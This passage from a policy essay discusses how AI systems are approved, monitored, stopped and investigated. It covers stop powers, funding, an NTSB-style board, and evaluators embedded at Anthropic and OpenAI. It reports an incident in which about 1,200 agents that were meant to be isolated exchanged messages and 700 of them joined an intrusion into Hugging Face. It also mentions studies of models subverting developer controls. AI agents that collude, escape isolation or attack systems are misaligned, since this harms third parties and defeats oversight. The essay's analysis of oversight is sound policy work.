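Larch's file covers only risks that somebody thought of. Carpenter and Ezell consider this limitation one of the main obstacles to FDA-style approval for AI, which they define as mandatory testing, with the regulator using the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Such approval works for drugs partly because regulators know where to look. Researchers have studied liver damage for decades and can estimate how likely a new drug is to cause it. Nobody has a comparable list of dangers for the most capable AI models, and it may be impossible to estimate the probability of the dangers people can name.

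Customers can train an AI model further or connect it to new tools, so a report about one version may be of little use for judging another. A shared database that recorded only the model's name would therefore combine reports about different products. Risk also starts earlier with AI than with drugs, because thieves can copy an unreleased model, while a dangerous drug that fails its trials can be stored safely.

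Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect products on the market and remove them, and the general requirement for review before sale followed in the 1930s. AI regulators could likewise use evidence from systems in use to decide what to test for. The monitor would have to pass that evidence back to the approver. If Larch's dangerous Portuguese replies led the approver to test the next model in ten languages, the warning would have done more good than the restriction alone.

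Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a weakness in the argument, which is that learning from experience is a poor strategy for a catastrophe that leaves no second chance.

### Giving the monitor's evidence legal force

A deadline for replies would address the FDA monitoring staff's complaint that their advice went unanswered. The EU's drug approval committee already has one, and American law gives the transport secretary 90 days to answer a National Transportation Safety Board recommendation in writing, with reasons for any refusal. The added work is mostly paperwork. A busy approver may send a quick refusal instead of not replying, but publishing the replies makes careless ones embarrassing.

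A monitor also needs answers from companies, but a separate monitor would lack control over market entry, which the AI Now Institute calls the FDA's "big stick". A law could give the monitor some of this leverage by barring the approver from considering a developer's next model until the developer has answered the monitor's questions about the current one. But a monitor with this power could hold up a useful product over a trivial question, so the developer would need a quick way to appeal.

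A stronger option lets the monitor open inquiries and order temporary restrictions itself. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that lawmakers have treated stopping an AI system as an engineering problem, as if a red button were enough. His example is a man who fell at the bottom of a Massachusetts escalator in February 2026, with his shirt tightening around his throat. For more than 20 minutes people passed without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. Perez says that lawmakers must settle four matters:

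- what it is technically possible to stop
- who may stop it
- what evidence justifies doing so
- whose knowledge counts in the decision

The last two matter most for the handoff. If the law says that a hospital's records or a customer's complaint can justify a restriction, the monitor does not have to wait to convince the approver or the developer. In July 2026 Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion into its systems without knowing who was behind it. According to Perez, OpenAI took another four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents, so during that time Hugging Face knew more about the harm than OpenAI did.

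Perez had two language models from rival laboratories classify about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of them, nothing stopped the system. For harms such as fraud or biased risk scores, somebody could usually have intervened but had no clear legal authority to do so. For robots, vehicles and AI agents, the technical means to intervene were usually missing. A monitor with legal powers could therefore help with the first group but not, on its own, with the second.

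The 80% is a rough guide. Mumtaz and colleagues found a recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of the incidents they studied from the same database. They excluded scams and misinformation, while Perez's incidents include fraud and deepfakes, and a fake video is hard to recall once it has spread.

Of the 40 AI laws, policies and other governance documents that Perez surveyed, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, which evidence to preserve or when the system may resume. He proposes a duty to keep systems stoppable at several points and an emergency public power over the infrastructure they run on. He also wants supervising authorities and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to the evidence.

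The monitor's powers need limits because shutting down an AI system can also cause harm. Operators shut down a chemical plant in steps because an abrupt halt can release the substances they are trying to contain. Suddenly shutting off a hospital's AI system might also be dangerous. The monitor could restrict one function before the whole system, and its order could lapse after 30 days unless the approver or a court extended it. In the United States, the law would have to state these powers explicitly. The AI Now Institute notes that since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

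### Money and expiry dates

Even a monitor with strong powers needs staff to use them. Ting's model and the FDA's old ban on using company fees for monitoring are both reasons to reserve money for monitoring, but the source of the money also matters. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that company fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates the use of these fees with the industry for five years at a time, and reports to companies on how it spent the money and whether it met its deadlines. A monitor funded this way would have to account for its work to the companies it watches.

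Legislators could instead impose a levy on developers and reserve a fixed share for monitoring. But the monitor would then have too much money in a quiet year and too little after a serious incident. A reserve fund would ease this if legislators did not spend it on something else.

Approvals that expire address a different problem, which is that nobody has to revisit a past decision. The approver can let a doubtful product's approval lapse without announcing that it made a mistake. The evidence that this works is thin, and renewal can easily become a formality. EU drug approvals have traditionally lasted five years before the first renewal. Strontium ranelate reached that point in 2009, but the heart restrictions followed only in 2013.

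Fixed-term approvals also create more work for the approver. If it assesses 20 new AI models a year, each approval lasts a year and each model stays in use for two, renewals double its workload. Developers also replace many models within a year, before a renewal is due. It may be better for an approval to expire when something important changes, such as the model gaining access to customers' bank accounts or having ten times as many users as the approver assumed. The monitor would be the first to know about such a change, so this rule would give it a reason to contact the approver before anything had gone wrong.

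### An investigator with no approvals to defend

Legislators can also leave approval and monitoring where they are and add a body that investigates why failures happen but neither approves nor regulates. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board within the Department of Transportation in 1967. In 1974 Congress made the Board fully independent, reasoning that no agency could investigate properly unless it was totally separate from the others.

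The Board has a small staff and relies on a "party system". After an accident it invites organisations with relevant expertise, such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, to supply engineers and records. The FAA always takes part in aviation cases. Lawyers and insurers cannot take part, and the Board's own staff write the analysis. The system suits AI because developers hold so much of the evidence. It also lets a company under investigation see the facts early and promote the explanation that most favours it, so an AI board would need enough expertise of its own to challenge that explanation.

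The Board reports that recipients have accepted more than 80% of its more than 15,000 recommendations. This is impressive for a body that cannot enforce them, but the figure does not show how quickly recipients acted or whether they rejected the most expensive proposals. After a collision in Connecticut in 1969, the Board began to call for systems that stop a train automatically when its crew fails to. Congress required them in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

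The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016. Since then, private groups have begun to do some of this work. In July 2026 METR outlined the questions that an outside investigation of a misbehaving AI agent should answer and the access it might require. In August METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, published a brief investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The initial account described a single system that strayed while pursuing its goal in a test. According to Perez, the later reports revealed that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them had joined the attack.

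That investigation took about five weeks and substantially changed the public account. But neither group has the legal power to demand evidence, so the next developer could refuse to provide it. A public board would need that power, and protection from the government in office. The United States set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, modelled partly on the transport board, but put it inside the Department of Homeland Security. In January 2025 the department dismissed all its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

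The main objection is that an investigator learns of problems only after they cause harm. Six months after the second 737 MAX crash, the transport board made recommendations about how the FAA assesses pilots' reactions. But the board does investigate some near misses, and AI produces many of them, including the false tip in Philadelphia. Speed is a harder problem, because the board often takes more than a year to investigate a major accident, whereas OpenAI deployed four successive models in about seven months. An AI board would have to publish interim findings, or its advice would often concern a model no longer in use. Even with interim findings, it could not replace a monitor that watches systems daily.

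### Evaluators who see both stages

In late 2026 two developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. They can follow a model during training, during internal use and after release, so no handoff between evaluators is needed.

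According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can remove evidence from what METR publishes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe where they depended on missing material, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

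The arrangement still revealed a difference that an outsider with only the public version of Anthropic's report could not have noticed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the confidential version, which was worded less confidently, and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

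Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. The concern about speed is reasonable if faster AI development is itself dangerous, but readers cannot tell whether it justified each redaction. Stricter terms are possible, since the companies in METR's earlier pilot with several developers, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, had no right to approve the industry-wide report.

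OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a narrower programme on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, including while staff are using the models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

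Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

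Critics said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators' access fell far short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which will probably discourage the employees with the most to report. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

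*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. The delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it also means that other companies that may have the same flaw learn of it later. A public monitor could receive the finding immediately and warn those companies in confidence.

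An evaluator that judges a model's risks acceptable before release may acquire some of an approver's bias. It also needs the developer's permission to stay, and it has no power to restrict a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions. A right of access like the one Perez proposes would require developers to show a public monitor the evidence they had removed from published reports. The monitor could then check the reports' conclusions without revealing the details to competitors.
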